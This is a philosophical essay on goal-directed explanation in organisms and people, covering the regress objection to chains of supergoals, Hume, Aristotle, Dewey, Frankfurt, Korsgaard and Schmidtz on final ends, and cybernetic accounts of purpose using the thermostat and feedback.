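# Goals, supergoals and the regress problem in explaining what organisms do

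## Explaining behaviour by goals, and the regress objection

A teleological explanation accounts for something by the end it serves (from the Greek *telos*, an end or aim). People explain much of what animals do in this way. When a thirsty dog crosses the kitchen and drinks from its bowl, people might say that it crossed the kitchen to drink. This explains the walk as a way of bringing about an outcome, drinking.

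The same walk can also be explained by mechanism. The dog had lost water, nerve cells responded to the change in its blood, other nerve cells drove its leg muscles, and its legs carried it across the floor. Each step causes the next, and the explanation does not refer to the walk's purpose. Both explanations can be true of the same animal. The Open University (1983) gave both in a television programme on animal behaviour, which described eating and drinking in terms of goals and then used animations to show how a network of neurons could determine when a rat eats or drinks.

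Even when a mechanism produces an animal's behaviour, knowing the animal's goal can help us predict what it will do. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts an observation by Gerd Sommerhoff, who worked on a general theory of goal-directed systems. If a rat has learned where the food is in a maze, and the maze is then flooded, the rat will swim from the entry to the food box. Swimming takes different movements from running, so we could not have predicted it from a list of the rat's muscular responses on the dry floor, but we can predict it from the goal. A complete account of the rat's nervous system would presumably predict the swimming too, but it would be much longer. Philosophers call this ability to reach the same end in different ways plasticity, and count it among the usual marks of a goal.

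Many things have mechanisms but no goals. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) compares a thirsty animal with a river in a drought. The animal will travel far to find a water hole, and a plant will send its roots deeper, but the river does nothing to refill itself. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe this division between passive things under natural laws and systems that direct themselves towards goals as a puzzle that has occupied philosophers for centuries. Animals are made of the same sort of matter as rivers, so unless we posit a supernatural exception to the causal order, their goals must arise within it.

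### Why a goal need not act from the future

The dog drinks after it walks. If the drinking explains the walk, a later event seems to cause an earlier one, and this has made many people suspicious of teleology altogether.

Worse, the later event sometimes never happens. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon that heads for the stream where it was born even though the stream has dried up. No future arrival could be causing this fish to swim, so whatever explains its swimming must exist by the time it sets out.

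An intention is the obvious candidate for the cause of a human action. If I intend on Monday to be in Paris on Friday, the intention can already affect what I do on Monday. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, wanted an explanation that also covered embryos and bacteria. He proposed an evolved program, mainly a set of genetic instructions, that encodes the endpoint and exists before the process starts. Okasha doubts that genes work much like a program, since their activity depends so heavily on context. He thinks an inner state that represents the endpoint, consciously or not, is a better prospect. An animal could compare such a state with its actual condition and then act to change the condition. Some animal behaviour does work like this, but it is less clear whether the growth of an embryo does. On all of these proposals the cause comes before the effect, and the future outcome is only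 what the present state is about or tends to produce.

### Goals above and below one another

A goal, broadly defined, is a state or outcome towards which a system directs its behaviour, whether or not the system represents it. Okasha notes that researchers on animal minds often use a stricter definition, under which behaviour is goal-directed only if it stems from a mental representation of the goal. An insect's hardwired flight towards a light is goal-directed under the broad definition but not the strict one. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins took the broad view in the Open University programme, explaining that for animals the concept of a goal does not mean conscious choice.

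A subgoal is a goal that a system pursues because it serves another goal, called its supergoal. The terms are relative, like "parent" and "child". Drinking is the supergoal of reaching the bowl and a subgoal of staying alive. A top goal is one that serves no further goal of the same system. A sheepdog's herding serves the farmer's goal of selling wool, but this doesn't prevent herding from being a top goal for the dog, because the dog doesn't have the goal of selling wool.

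Opinions differ on what an animal's highest goal is. The Open University put the perpetuation of genes at the top and reserved the word "supergoal" for that level, with survival, eating and drinking below it, and obtaining food and water below those. Center Leo Apostel's research outline, *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, makes survival the primary goal and all others subordinate to it. According to Okasha, evolutionary biologists commonly speak of survival and reproduction together, or of maximising fitness, as the highest goal, with finding food, attracting mates and raising young as intermediate goals.

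### The objection

Explaining behaviour by goals invites a further "why?" *Grounds for Cognition* (2015) follows a chain of such questions about animal minds. On its account, organisms need information about their environments because they must guide themselves to their goals. They must do that because goals must be satisfied, which requires the organism to locate them. This leaves the question of why organisms would have goals in the first place.

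The regress objection turns this last question into an argument.

1. An organism behaves as it does because it has a certain goal.
2. Something must explain why the organism has that goal, and what explains it must be a further goal.
3. Premise 2 applies to the further goal as well. So the chain of goals goes on for ever, or it comes back to a goal already in it, or it stops at a goal that no goal explains.
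4. None of these outcomes explains why the organism has the goals it has.

Therefore goals cannot fully explain goals. A critic who also concludes that goals do not explain behaviour must assume that nothing can explain anything until it has itself been explained. Hardly anyone accepts this assumption elsewhere. A falling branch explains the dent in a car even if nobody knows why the branch fell. Still, the inability of goals to fully explain goals is awkward for anyone who thinks that having goals is what distinguishes the dog from the river.

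An endless chain of supergoals would give a finite animal infinitely many goals. This may be less absurd than it sounds if goals need not be represented in the brain, but it is hard to see what in a dog's behaviour could distinguish a thousand levels of goals from a thousand and one.

Explaining goals in a circle avoids an infinite regress. For example, a lion hunts in order to eat, and eats in order to have the strength to hunt. Both statements are true, and each explains one goal given the other, but together they don't explain why the lion has these goals at all. The circle only links the two goals, so a creature that neither hunted nor ate would fit it equally well.

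Stopping the chain at an unexplained goal contradicts premise 2, but that is a problem only for people who accept premise 2. The harder problem is justifying where to stop. If survival is the top goal and nothing explains it, then nothing explains why the top goal is survival rather than standing in the rain. And if a chain can end at survival without explanation, someone could just as well end it at drinking, or at reaching the bowl. Every goal lower down depends on the one at the end, so an arbitrary choice there makes the whole chain look arbitrary.

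### What a goal is for, and how it came about

"Why does this animal have that goal?" can be a question about purpose (what the goal is for) or about origin (how the animal came to have it). If it is about purpose, the answer is a further goal. If it is about origin, the answer can be a history or a mechanism, which may or may not involve goals.

The questions of what a goal is for and how the organism came to have it usually have similar answers, so confusing them does no harm. In some cases, though, the answers are completely different. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm. Every evening an infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass, clamps its jaws on the tip and stays there. If we treat reaching the tip as the ant's goal, as its behaviour suggests, that goal serves no purpose for the ant. It makes the ant more likely to be eaten by a sheep, and so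 works against the survival and reproduction that most of its other behaviour serves. The ant has this goal because the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, changed the ant's behaviour.

Ordinary biological language hides the difference between ultimate explanations of why a behaviour evolved and proximate explanations of what sets it going now. Some biologists will say that worker honeybees eat the eggs other workers lay because they want the queen's offspring to be the ones that grow up. Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for that to be what moves it. Properly understood, the remark is an ultimate explanation, shorthand for part of how the behaviour evolved, but it is worded as a proximate explanation that gives the bee's purpose.

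Premise 2 can also be read in two ways. Read as a claim about purpose, it means that every goal serves a further goal, and there is no particular reason to believe that. If an organism has a top goal, "nothing further" may be the correct answer to what that goal is for. People remain dissatisfied with this answer because they still want to know why the organism has that goal.

When read as being about origins, premise 2 is the claim that every goal came about through a further goal. It is reasonable to insist that something explains each goal, since an animal's having a goal is a fact about it, like the colour of its fur, and such facts have causes. But this gives no reason to think the cause must be another goal. *Grounds for Cognition* stops citing goals at this point. It says organisms have goals because they are material systems "genetically programmed to maintain and replicate themselves".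 One might object that maintaining and replicating oneself already sounds like a goal, and a definition alone can't settle whether it is one. Still, the explanation now describes what sort of thing an organism is instead of citing a purpose behind it.

The objection seems plausible because premise 2 conflates two readings, one about a goal's origin and the other about its purpose. It is convincing that something must explain how every goal originated, but the expectation that this explanation will be another goal comes from asking what the goal is for.

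The critic can reply that the ant's goal of climbing did come from another goal, since the fluke that caused the climbing has, in the same wide sense of the word, the goal of reaching a sheep. To judge whether this reply rescues the objection, it helps to know what makes a regress bad.

### Vicious and harmless regresses

An endless series can be harmless, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the natural numbers as an example. Zero has a successor, one. One also has a successor, which cannot be zero or one and so must be a new number, and the same reasoning applies again without end. This regress commits arithmetic to infinitely many numbers, which few people mind because nobody had an independent reason to think there were only finitely many.

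The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a vicious regress with an example about borrowed sugar. Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna. Breanna had none either and got the bag from Craig, who got it from Devi, and so on. If the chain is finite, Anne's sugar came from the last person in it, who ends up a bag short. If the chain never ends, Anne has gained a bag even though nobody has lost one.

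The philosopher Ricki Bliss holds that whether a regress is harmful depends on what it is meant to explain. Suppose each person in an endless chain borrows sugar from the next. The regress is harmless if we only want to know where each person's sugar came from, but it doesn't explain why there is any sugar in the chain at all. Graham Priest makes the same point with an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if its neighbour on one side activates it. All of them may be active, or all passive. If all are active, each object's neighbour explains why that object is active, but nothing in the row explains why the whole row is active rather than passive. Other philosophers are less tolerant of regresses. Jonathan Schaffer thinks that if everything depended for its existence on something further, existence would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved".

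An endless chain of goals would be like Priest's row. It could explain each of the dog's goals by the next, but not why the dog has goals at all when the river has none. The regress objection is about why the dog has any goals, so for the purposes of that objection the chain is vicious.

The philosopher Bob Hale distinguishes transmissive from non-transmissive explanations of why something has a feature. In a transmissive explanation, it has the feature partly because something else has it. In the sugar example, Breanna can only pass on a bag that she has. In a non-transmissive explanation, the other thing may also have the feature, but the explanation would work even if it didn't.

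Saying what a subgoal is for means citing its supergoal, which is also what makes it a goal. For example, reaching the water bowl is a goal for a dog only because drinking is one, and once the dog has drunk its fill, it stops trying to reach the bowl. If every goal were a subgoal, each would get its status as a goal from another, and that status would have no source.

An explanation of where a goal came from need not appeal to another goal, which answers the critic's point about the fluke. Even if the fluke has a goal, it acts on the ant by physical means, and the same interference would make the ant climb if the fluke had no goal. It is fair to ask where the fluke's own behaviour came from, but the explanation of the ant's climbing does not depend on the answer.

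### The replies on offer

Philosophers and scientists have answered the objection in five main ways.

- The chain can stop at an end that the organism wants for itself, as it does for Aristotle, who argued that there must be a highest good.
- One can accept a goal that comes from outside, like the "original" goals in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which someone imposes on the system, or the goals of the robot models that, according to *Where do goals come from?* (2014), designers have to specify by hand.
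- A history that contains no goals can explain the top goal, and the usual candidate is natural selection, to which Heylighen traces even an animal's habit of spitting out a bitter berry.
- The chain can close on itself, as in *A Matter of Time* (2026), where a living organisation generates its own most primitive goal, which is to become and remain a viable unity.
- Goals can be attributions that observers make, a view close to that of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

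These replies challenge different parts of the argument. If some end is wanted for itself, then not every goal serves another. The replies that trace goals to an outside source or to a history both concern origins, but a designer has goals too, so appealing to one may only move the question to someone else. Closing the chain means defending a kind of circle against premise 4, and a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy may help. In a plain circle two items explain each other, as with the lion's hunting and eating. In a holistic explanation the features of the whole system explain why its members are as they are. The view that goals are attributions challenges premise 1, since on that view the dog has no goal that could literally cause anything. Its defenders must then explain why attributing goals works so well for dogs and so badly for rivers.

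A successful reply must explain why the chain of goals ends or loops back on itself where it does, without introducing another goal under a different name. It must also explain why the organism has this top goal rather than another. Otherwise, stopping at survival is no better than stopping at the water bowl. The reply should also preserve everyday explanations. Whatever turns out to lie behind thirst, it should still be true, or as good as true, that the dog crossed the kitchen to drink.

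## A man asked why he exercises, and where reasons end

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he replies that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thought that nobody could.

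The man could also have answered that he wants health because he needs it to do his job, that he works because he wants money, and that he wants money because it brings him pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. So health can have two supergoals, with one chain of reasons ending in avoiding pain and the other in pleasure.

Hume concluded that one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another. Something must be desirable "on its own account", because it agrees directly with human feeling. Philosophers call anything a person pursues for its own sake a final end. A final end need not be a top goal, because people can want a thing both for itself and for what it brings. Someone may run both because she loves it and because it keeps her healthy.

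Hume asserted that an endless chain is impossible without saying why, but an earlier remark in the same appendix supplies a reason. He wrote that if we were indifferent to an end, we would be just as indifferent to the means. An endless chain of means would therefore give the man nothing to care about. A circle of means, which Hume doesn't discuss, has the same problem. If a man exercises to stay fit for work, works to earn money and earns money to pay for the gym, and gets nothing else out of any of it, he has no reason to continue.

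Hume gave the example as the last of five arguments that reason alone cannot produce moral judgments. The man can learn by reasoning that exercise will keep him healthy, but reasoning can't make him care about being healthy. Hume thought that virtue, too, must appeal to some feeling, since people want it for itself and without reward.

Even if the man can give no reason for hating pain, other people can explain why he hates it. Pain often accompanies injury, and animals that didn't mind injury would have tended to die young. This would be a cause of his hatred but not its purpose, since he doesn't hate pain in order to leave descendants. Hume instead traced people's likes and dislikes to the constitution of animals, and ultimately to a "Supreme Will" that gave each being its nature. His explanation therefore extended to a creator with purposes of its own. The man's own chain of purposes ends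 at pain whether we explain his hatred by a creator or by natural selection.

### One end or many

Aristotle had argued against endless chains more than two thousand years earlier, at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He reasoned that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on without limit and our desire would be empty and futile. So if there is an end we want for itself, and we want everything else for the sake of it, that end must be the highest good.

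Even if every chain of purposes must end, it doesn't follow that all chains end in the same highest good. Every bus route in a city ends somewhere, but the routes may end at different stops. In logical notation, "every chain ends in something" is ∀c ∃e (c ends in e), and "there is something in which every chain ends" is ∃e ∀c (c ends in e). The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa. Hume's man has two ends, avoiding pain and getting pleasure, unless we combine them into one. Aristotle may not have inferred a single good from the fact that every chain ends. He introduced the single good with an "if", and only later argued that happiness fits the description.

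The philosopher Joe Mintoff may offer a better reason for thinking that a person's ends belong to one larger end. He describes someone with several final ends, such as a career and a family, who has to fit them together and decide which takes priority. The aim of realising them all well enough then explains his everyday choices, and Mintoff thinks we can treat the separate ends as parts of this larger one. Kleinig regards it as contestable whether all of a person's ends fall under one end such as living well. Even where they do, the larger end only arranges the smaller ones. The man wants a good balance between work and family because he already cares about both.

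The same caution applies to animals. A dog's drinking and its care for its puppies may each serve a top goal, but not necessarily the same one. A claim that both serve survival therefore needs more evidence than the fact that each chain of goals ends.

An end like living well is also too vague to act on until somebody fills in the details. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a study of Aristotle, argues that people can fill them in rationally, by choosing the version of the ultimate end that fits best with all their other ends. If so, the goal at the top of the chain partly depends on the goals below it, and people can keep revising it as those goals change.

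### Dewey on ends that are never final

The American philosopher John Dewey objected to the idea that action leads up to a fixed end. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he defined ends as foreseen consequences that influence what a person decides to do now, and called them ends-in-view. On his account, they arise in the middle of activity. People first threw things without any purpose, noticed that they liked some of the results, and began throwing to get those results again. Later they made targets because a target made throwing more interesting. Activity also continues after an end is reached, since even a sailor who arrives in harbour has to start doing something else.

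Dewey returned to the subject in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he thought people start to deliberate when something blocks a habit or an impulse. They imagine ways out of the difficulty, compare the consequences, and settle on a new end-in-view. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it until she finds that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give up ice cream, take pills with it or buy a lactose-free kind. After considering whether the pills have side effects and how the substitute tastes, she forms a new goal, which is to eat lactose-free ice cream.

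What a person gives up for an end also shows how much it matters to him. McDonald quotes Dewey's view that the measure is how much care a person gives to the means, whatever he says about the end's value. Dewey also warned against looking at one end alone. A finger held close to the eye can hide a mountain, and a person who thinks only about the result he wants can similarly overlook everything else his action will cause.

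Dewey would have described Hume's man differently. Dewey (1964) wrote that a man's idea of the health he hopes to attain is itself a means of directing his actions. Perhaps the man got out of breath on the stairs. The idea of being healthy helps him choose between swimming and walking. If the exercise hurts his knees or takes up every evening, he may settle for being slightly less fit. When he is fit enough, he will stop thinking about his health and turn to something else.

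This is a good description of how people revise their goals, but it doesn't get rid of final ends. Dewey separates the idea of health from the health that the man hopes to reach. The idea may be a means, but the man wants to be healthy, and he may still want that for its own sake.

Dewey also leaves the liking unexplained. The throwers liked some results and disliked others, and the woman with the stomach ache cares about taste and dislikes bother. According to the encyclopedia, a value judgment in Dewey's theory predicts that an action will have consequences people will value, so every test of an end relies on some further valuing. The woman can question this valuing too if it causes trouble later, as Dewey could reply, but she will need other likes and dislikes to judge it by. Dewey may be right that no end has to stay final for ever. At any one time, though, someone who judges ends by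 their consequences must care about some of those consequences without a further reason, which is all Hume claimed.

The idea of a blocked activity has a similar gap. A fallen tree can block a stream or a walker, but only the walker has a problem. To explain the difference, we would have to say why continuing the walk matters to the walker. Dewey's answer begins with the impulses people are born with, which move a baby before it has any idea of an end. This partly explains where ends come from without citing an earlier end.

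### Stopping the chain in the person

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a person's ordinary desires from desires about those desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that want. The second desire then gives him a standard for judging the first. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, asks why anyone should accept the second desire as a standard. If the smoker must judge it by a third desire, and the third by a fourth, the regress begins again among his own desires.

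Frankfurt's early answer was that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, and so deciding that no further question remains. Piper replies that people cannot decide this. If the desire was doubtful, it remains so after the person stops questioning it, and he may have stopped only because he was tired or bored.

Frankfurt later gave more weight to what a person cannot help caring about. A father who asks himself whether to care about his daughter usually finds that he has no choice. In a 1992 passage quoted in David Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (2008), Frankfurt argued that people can't consider what their final ends should be unless they already care about some things, because otherwise they would have no way to compare the options. He added that these initial concerns may change later.

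This version doesn't depend on a decision, so Piper's first objection doesn't apply to it. But Piper also imagines a person whose most urgent desire is to spend her evenings howling at the moon, and points out that having a desire doesn't show that it is worth having. Finding that she can't give it up wouldn't show this either. The philosopher Gary Watson tried to stop the regress with reason instead, by appealing to the ends that a person, in a cool moment, would include in a defensible life. Piper answers that calling an end defensible doesn't make it so. The person who howls at the moon can claim that her life is defensible too, unless Watson says what makes a life defensible.

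Such desires may still be open to rational criticism. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts Hume's view that an action results from wanting something for itself and believing that the action will bring it about, though he thinks other people can criticise some of these wants. One ground, which he takes from Bernard Williams, is that a person doesn't want something he would want if he imagined it vividly. Another is that his wants are incoherent. But a very odd set of wants can be perfectly coherent, so in *The Moral Problem*, thirty years earlier, Smith also required a want to be shared by everyone whose wants survived the other criticisms. He now thinks this answer was wrong, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

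Piper and Smith want to know whether a person has good reason to have her final ends. We can explain her behaviour without answering that question. If she wants to howl at the moon, that desire explains where she spends her evenings, even if she has little reason to have it. Her life history explains how she came to have the desire, but it need not show that the desire is sensible.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the chain of reasons ends at the person's ability to choose. Samuel Kahn explains her reasoning in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023), using the example of eating a piece of chocolate.

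1. If I decide to eat the chocolate, I take eating it to be objectively good. Korsgaard counts a thing as objectively good if it is good unconditionally, or if it is good on some condition and the condition holds.
2. Eating chocolate is not good unconditionally. It is good only if I want to.
3. Wanting to is not enough. People with gout may crave red meat, but eating it makes them worse. Satisfying the want must also contribute to my happiness.
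4. My happiness is good only if I deserve it, and I deserve it only if I have a good will.
5. A good will is good unconditionally, and it is nothing more than my capacity for rational choice, exercised well. So I must regard that capacity as unconditionally good.

I don't value the capacity just because it belongs to someone who likes coffee or enjoys philosophy, so to be consistent, I must respect it in everyone.

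Not everyone accepts the first step. Smith mentions perverse people who act on considerations that they think count against what they are doing. Korsgaard has to say that people are confused or lying if they claim not to care that their ends are bad.

Even if every step is sound, the result is not a chain of supergoals, because nobody eats chocolate in order to have a good will. A supergoal is something that the person is trying to bring about, whereas each step gives a condition that the previous thing's goodness depends on. Korsgaard's argument is about what else people must value if they already have goals, and it doesn't explain why anyone likes chocolate.

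As it stands, the argument doesn't apply to a dog either, since in Korsgaard's view a dog is not aware of the grounds on which it acts. She has tried to extend the argument to animals. Some of what we value for ourselves, such as freedom from suffering, is good for us because we are animals, so she thinks consistency requires us to value animal nature wherever it occurs. Kahn attacks only this extension. He says we can be consistent either by valuing animal nature in general or by valuing our own only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard thinks nobody could sincerely take the second option, because a person who was about to lose their reason, and could decide whether they would then be tortured, would not say that the torture didn't matter.

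Kahn thinks that some people would. When he asks his students whether they should fear torture that will happen after their memories are erased, only a few say yes. This is weak evidence of what people would say in Korsgaard's case, because it is an informal impression and concerns losing memory rather than reason. But Kahn's argument requires only that some people sincerely value their animal nature in the restricted way. Either way, the dispute is about what people owe to animals and doesn't settle why animals have goals.

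### How a person gains a new final end

Hume's man and Frankfurt's father find that they already care about certain things. People also acquire new final ends, often while pursuing something else. Schmidtz's example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career and the goals it would give her. Eventually she decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends.

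Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. Kate chose surgery in order to settle on a career, but it doesn't follow that she now operates on people for that reason, so surgery need not be a subgoal of having a career. Schmidtz suggests that his own love of writing could have a similar history. He may have cultivated it knowing that good things happen to people who love to write, and it may have helped him get a university job, but he could still want to write after he retires.

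The difference shows when the earlier goal disappears. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason for being one as soon as she stopped caring about prestige. Her goal of settling on a career disappears because she has achieved it, but her commitment to surgery remains, and she may still value having a career. Schmidtz compares this to his parked car, which he always values but would pursue only if the brake failed on a hill.

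Surgery isn't a way of pursuing the earlier goal either. Someone who goes for a two-mile run for aerobic exercise is getting exercise by running. But Kate isn't choosing a career by studying at medical school, because she has already chosen one.

Schmidtz accepts that some people continue to treat their careers as a way of making money or keeping busy. Whether Kate is one of them depends on her psychology, not on the definitions. If she would switch without regret to an equally secure career in another field, she probably still wants surgery as a means to having a career. If she would miss the operating theatre, she has probably come to want surgery for itself.

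Such a change doesn't have to happen in a single decision. People who want someone to love usually come to love a particular person gradually, by spending time together and getting used to looking after each other, until each wants the other's happiness for its own sake. Their wish to have someone to love was a maieutic end, and they achieved it largely through habit.

Schmidtz then uses maieutic ends to close the chain into a circle. Settling on a career is one way of finding things to live for, which helps a person survive by strengthening their will to live. Survival begins as an instinct, but once Kate cares about surgery and her family, it also becomes a means of pursuing them. She then has a justification for every end in the circle. Schmidtz considers the circle harmless because its links are claims about the world that could be false. Having things to live for might, for example,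 do nothing for people's chances of survival.

Schmidtz maintains that justifying every link justifies the whole chain. This may be true of justification, since every choice Kate makes now has a reason. But her circle of reasons, like the lion's circle of hunting and eating, doesn't explain why she has ends at all. Schmidtz's own account begins with a desire for survival that the circle did not produce. He compares this desire to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at first and then leaves behind. He also concedes that the argument cannot start for people with no desire to live, unless some other desire, perhaps for happiness or an escape from boredom, can take its place.

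People can also acquire new ends without looking for them. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt noted in his *Ethics* (1886) that acting on one motive often leads to experiences that change a person's motives. He called this the heterogony of ends, which means roughly that ends arise out of something different from themselves. Suppose a woman goes to an art exhibition to spend an evening with a friend, sees a painting there and wants to own it. Her wish for company helps explain how she came to want the painting, but she doesn't want the painting for the sake of company. Dewey's throwers gained their ends in much the same way, by liking what happened when they threw.

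Kate's goal of being a surgeon arose more deliberately than the wish for the painting, because she was trying to acquire a goal. In both cases, an earlier goal helps explain how the new one arose, but the new goal does not serve the earlier one. The regress objection leaves out goals of this kind. Kate can truthfully say that being a surgeon isn't for anything else, and still explain how she came to want it by describing a purpose she had at sixteen.

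Explanations like Kate's can't account for all of a person's goals. She wanted a career before she wanted to be a surgeon, and perhaps she wanted to please her parents before that. But her life had a beginning, so unless she has had infinitely many goals, at least one of them did not come from pursuing an earlier one. Bodily needs are the obvious place to look for such a goal. Dewey pointed out that a newborn sucks at the breast and gets milk without any idea that sucking will feed it. If goals need not be represented in the mind, feeding is a goal of the baby's behaviour, and the baby did not acquire it by pursuing anything else.

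## A thermostat, and goals given from outside

A thermostat also has a goal that it didn't acquire by pursuing an earlier one, and it is much easier to understand than a baby. Suppose its owner sets it to 20°C. A sensor measures the air temperature, T, and the thermostat compares this with the setting, r. Engineers call r the reference signal and the difference, e = r − T, the error. The thermostat switches the boiler on when the error rises above half a degree and off when it falls below minus half a degree. In between, it leaves the boiler as it is, so that the boiler doesn't constantly switch on and off.

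Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* uses the thermostat as its standard example of a system with a goal. The goal is the set temperature, and the thermostat counteracts disturbances such as draughts, open windows and cold weather. When the room is too cold, the boiler warms it, the warmer air reaches the sensor, and the error, which is the difference between the actual and set temperatures, shrinks. Engineers call this negative feedback because the error causes a change that reduces it.

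### Purpose without a cause in the future

The best-known attempt to explain purpose by feedback is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which a thing reaches a definite relation to another object or event. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

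Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that only some machines are purposeful. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can just as easily fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it steers by signals from the target ship. If the ship turns, the signals change and the torpedo turns too.

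The collision comes after the steering, so it does not cause the steering. In a thermostat, too, causes come before their effects. If the room is at 18°C at six o'clock, that temperature and the setting together turn the boiler on. The room may reach 20°C at seven, but this has no effect on what happens at six. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had become discredited mainly because people had defined it as requiring a cause that comes after its effect. They reserved the word for behaviour that depends on the error, the gap between a thing's present state and its goal. Such behaviour can be as deterministic as any other.

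Feedback can also explain how purposeful behaviour goes wrong. Suppose a machine chases a moving light and turns too far. It then overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. People with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings further from side to side as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in such movements.

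### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

Feedback happens inside a system, where observers often can't see it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel instead defended a definition based on behaviour in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). On his view, a system's behaviour is directed to a state if it is plastic and persistent with respect to that state. It is plastic if the system can reach the state by different routes or from different starting points, as the rat could in the flooded maze. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the state.

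Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. When someone drinks a lot, the kidneys take water out of the blood faster and the muscles release less water into it. When someone sweats, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. The system is plastic, because it can return to 90% from above or below, and persistent, because it compensates for each disturbance. The thermostat is also plastic and persistent.

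A marble in a bowl also fits this definition. It settles at the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it away. Nagel accepted that a definition which let in every such process would be useless. He added that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment doesn't fix the values of the others. The marble fails this condition because the laws of physics fix how strongly it is pulled back at each point on the side, whereas no law of physics requires kidneys to work harder after a drink.

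In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests six versions of this and related conditions and rejects them all. If a system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since gravity and temperature both affect its swing. If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it qualifies. Requiring the two to coordinate excludes that pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the blood.

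In a later version of his account, Nagel said that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is put together. A steam engine's governor, for example, controls the engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that a marble, too, stops returning to the bottom of a bowl if someone breaks the bowl. Bedau also argues that more complicated causes aren't enough, since a pendulum whose length depended on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge would still have no goal.

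According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a goal-directed system must actively intervene to reach a state that would not otherwise be stable, a condition that is not on Bedau's list. This excludes the marble, which returns to the bottom without doing any work, but not the thermostat, which burns fuel to keep a room warm in winter. It doesn't exclude the Sun either. If nuclear fusion in the core speeds up, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. The Sun supplies its own energy and corrects its own disturbances, yet few people would say that it aims at a steady temperature.

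One difference between the thermostat and the Sun is that the thermostat has a separate setting, which its owner can change without rebuilding anything else. Requiring a separate setting may be too strict, though. In Nagel's simplified picture of the blood, 90% water is just the level at which the kidneys and muscles balance, and no organ needs to store that number.

### Missing goals and rival goals

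The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two more problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). One is that behaviour can be directed at something that doesn't exist, as with the salmon whose home stream has dried up, or a torpedo that searches an empty sea and gets no signals from any ship. If having a goal means standing in some relation to the goal object, neither the salmon nor the torpedo has a goal.

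The thermostat suggests a solution. If the boiler runs out of oil, the room may never reach 20°C, but the thermostat still has its setting and still switches the boiler on. A defender of Nagel could add that the salmon would reach its stream if the stream still had water. This reply doesn't work for goals that are impossible to reach. Someone can search for the largest prime number, for example, even though there isn't one. Something in her must make this her goal, such as her idea of what she is looking for.

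Scheffler's other problem is that behaviour can fit several goals equally well. The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C, but it also keeps its own sensor at 20°C. We can separate these two goals by putting a warm lamp under the thermostat. The sensor heats up, the boiler switches off, and the room gets cold, so the behaviour fits the goal of keeping the sensor at 20°C. Biologists can do similar tests. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant and probably also helps them avoid predators. Experiments with artificial light show that they are responding to the light.

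Some goals are harder to separate. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers an animal that catches flies but sometimes swallows a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. It could be after flies and making mistakes, or it could be after anything small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is probably after flies.

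The thermostat has no other behaviour to look at. When the lamp warms the sensor to the set temperature while the room is still cold, this is a mistake only because the owner wanted a warm room.

### Where the set temperature comes from

The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C because its owner chose that temperature, perhaps because she feels cold at 18°C. This explains where the thermostat's goal comes from, but the owner has goals too, and their origin also needs explaining.

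A system's goal is derived if the system has it only because another system with goals made the system that way or uses it that way. A goal is original if the system has it in its own right. (*A General Theory of Intelligence* uses "original" differently, for goals that someone imposes.) The thermostat's goal looks derived, and the owner's wish for comfort looks original.

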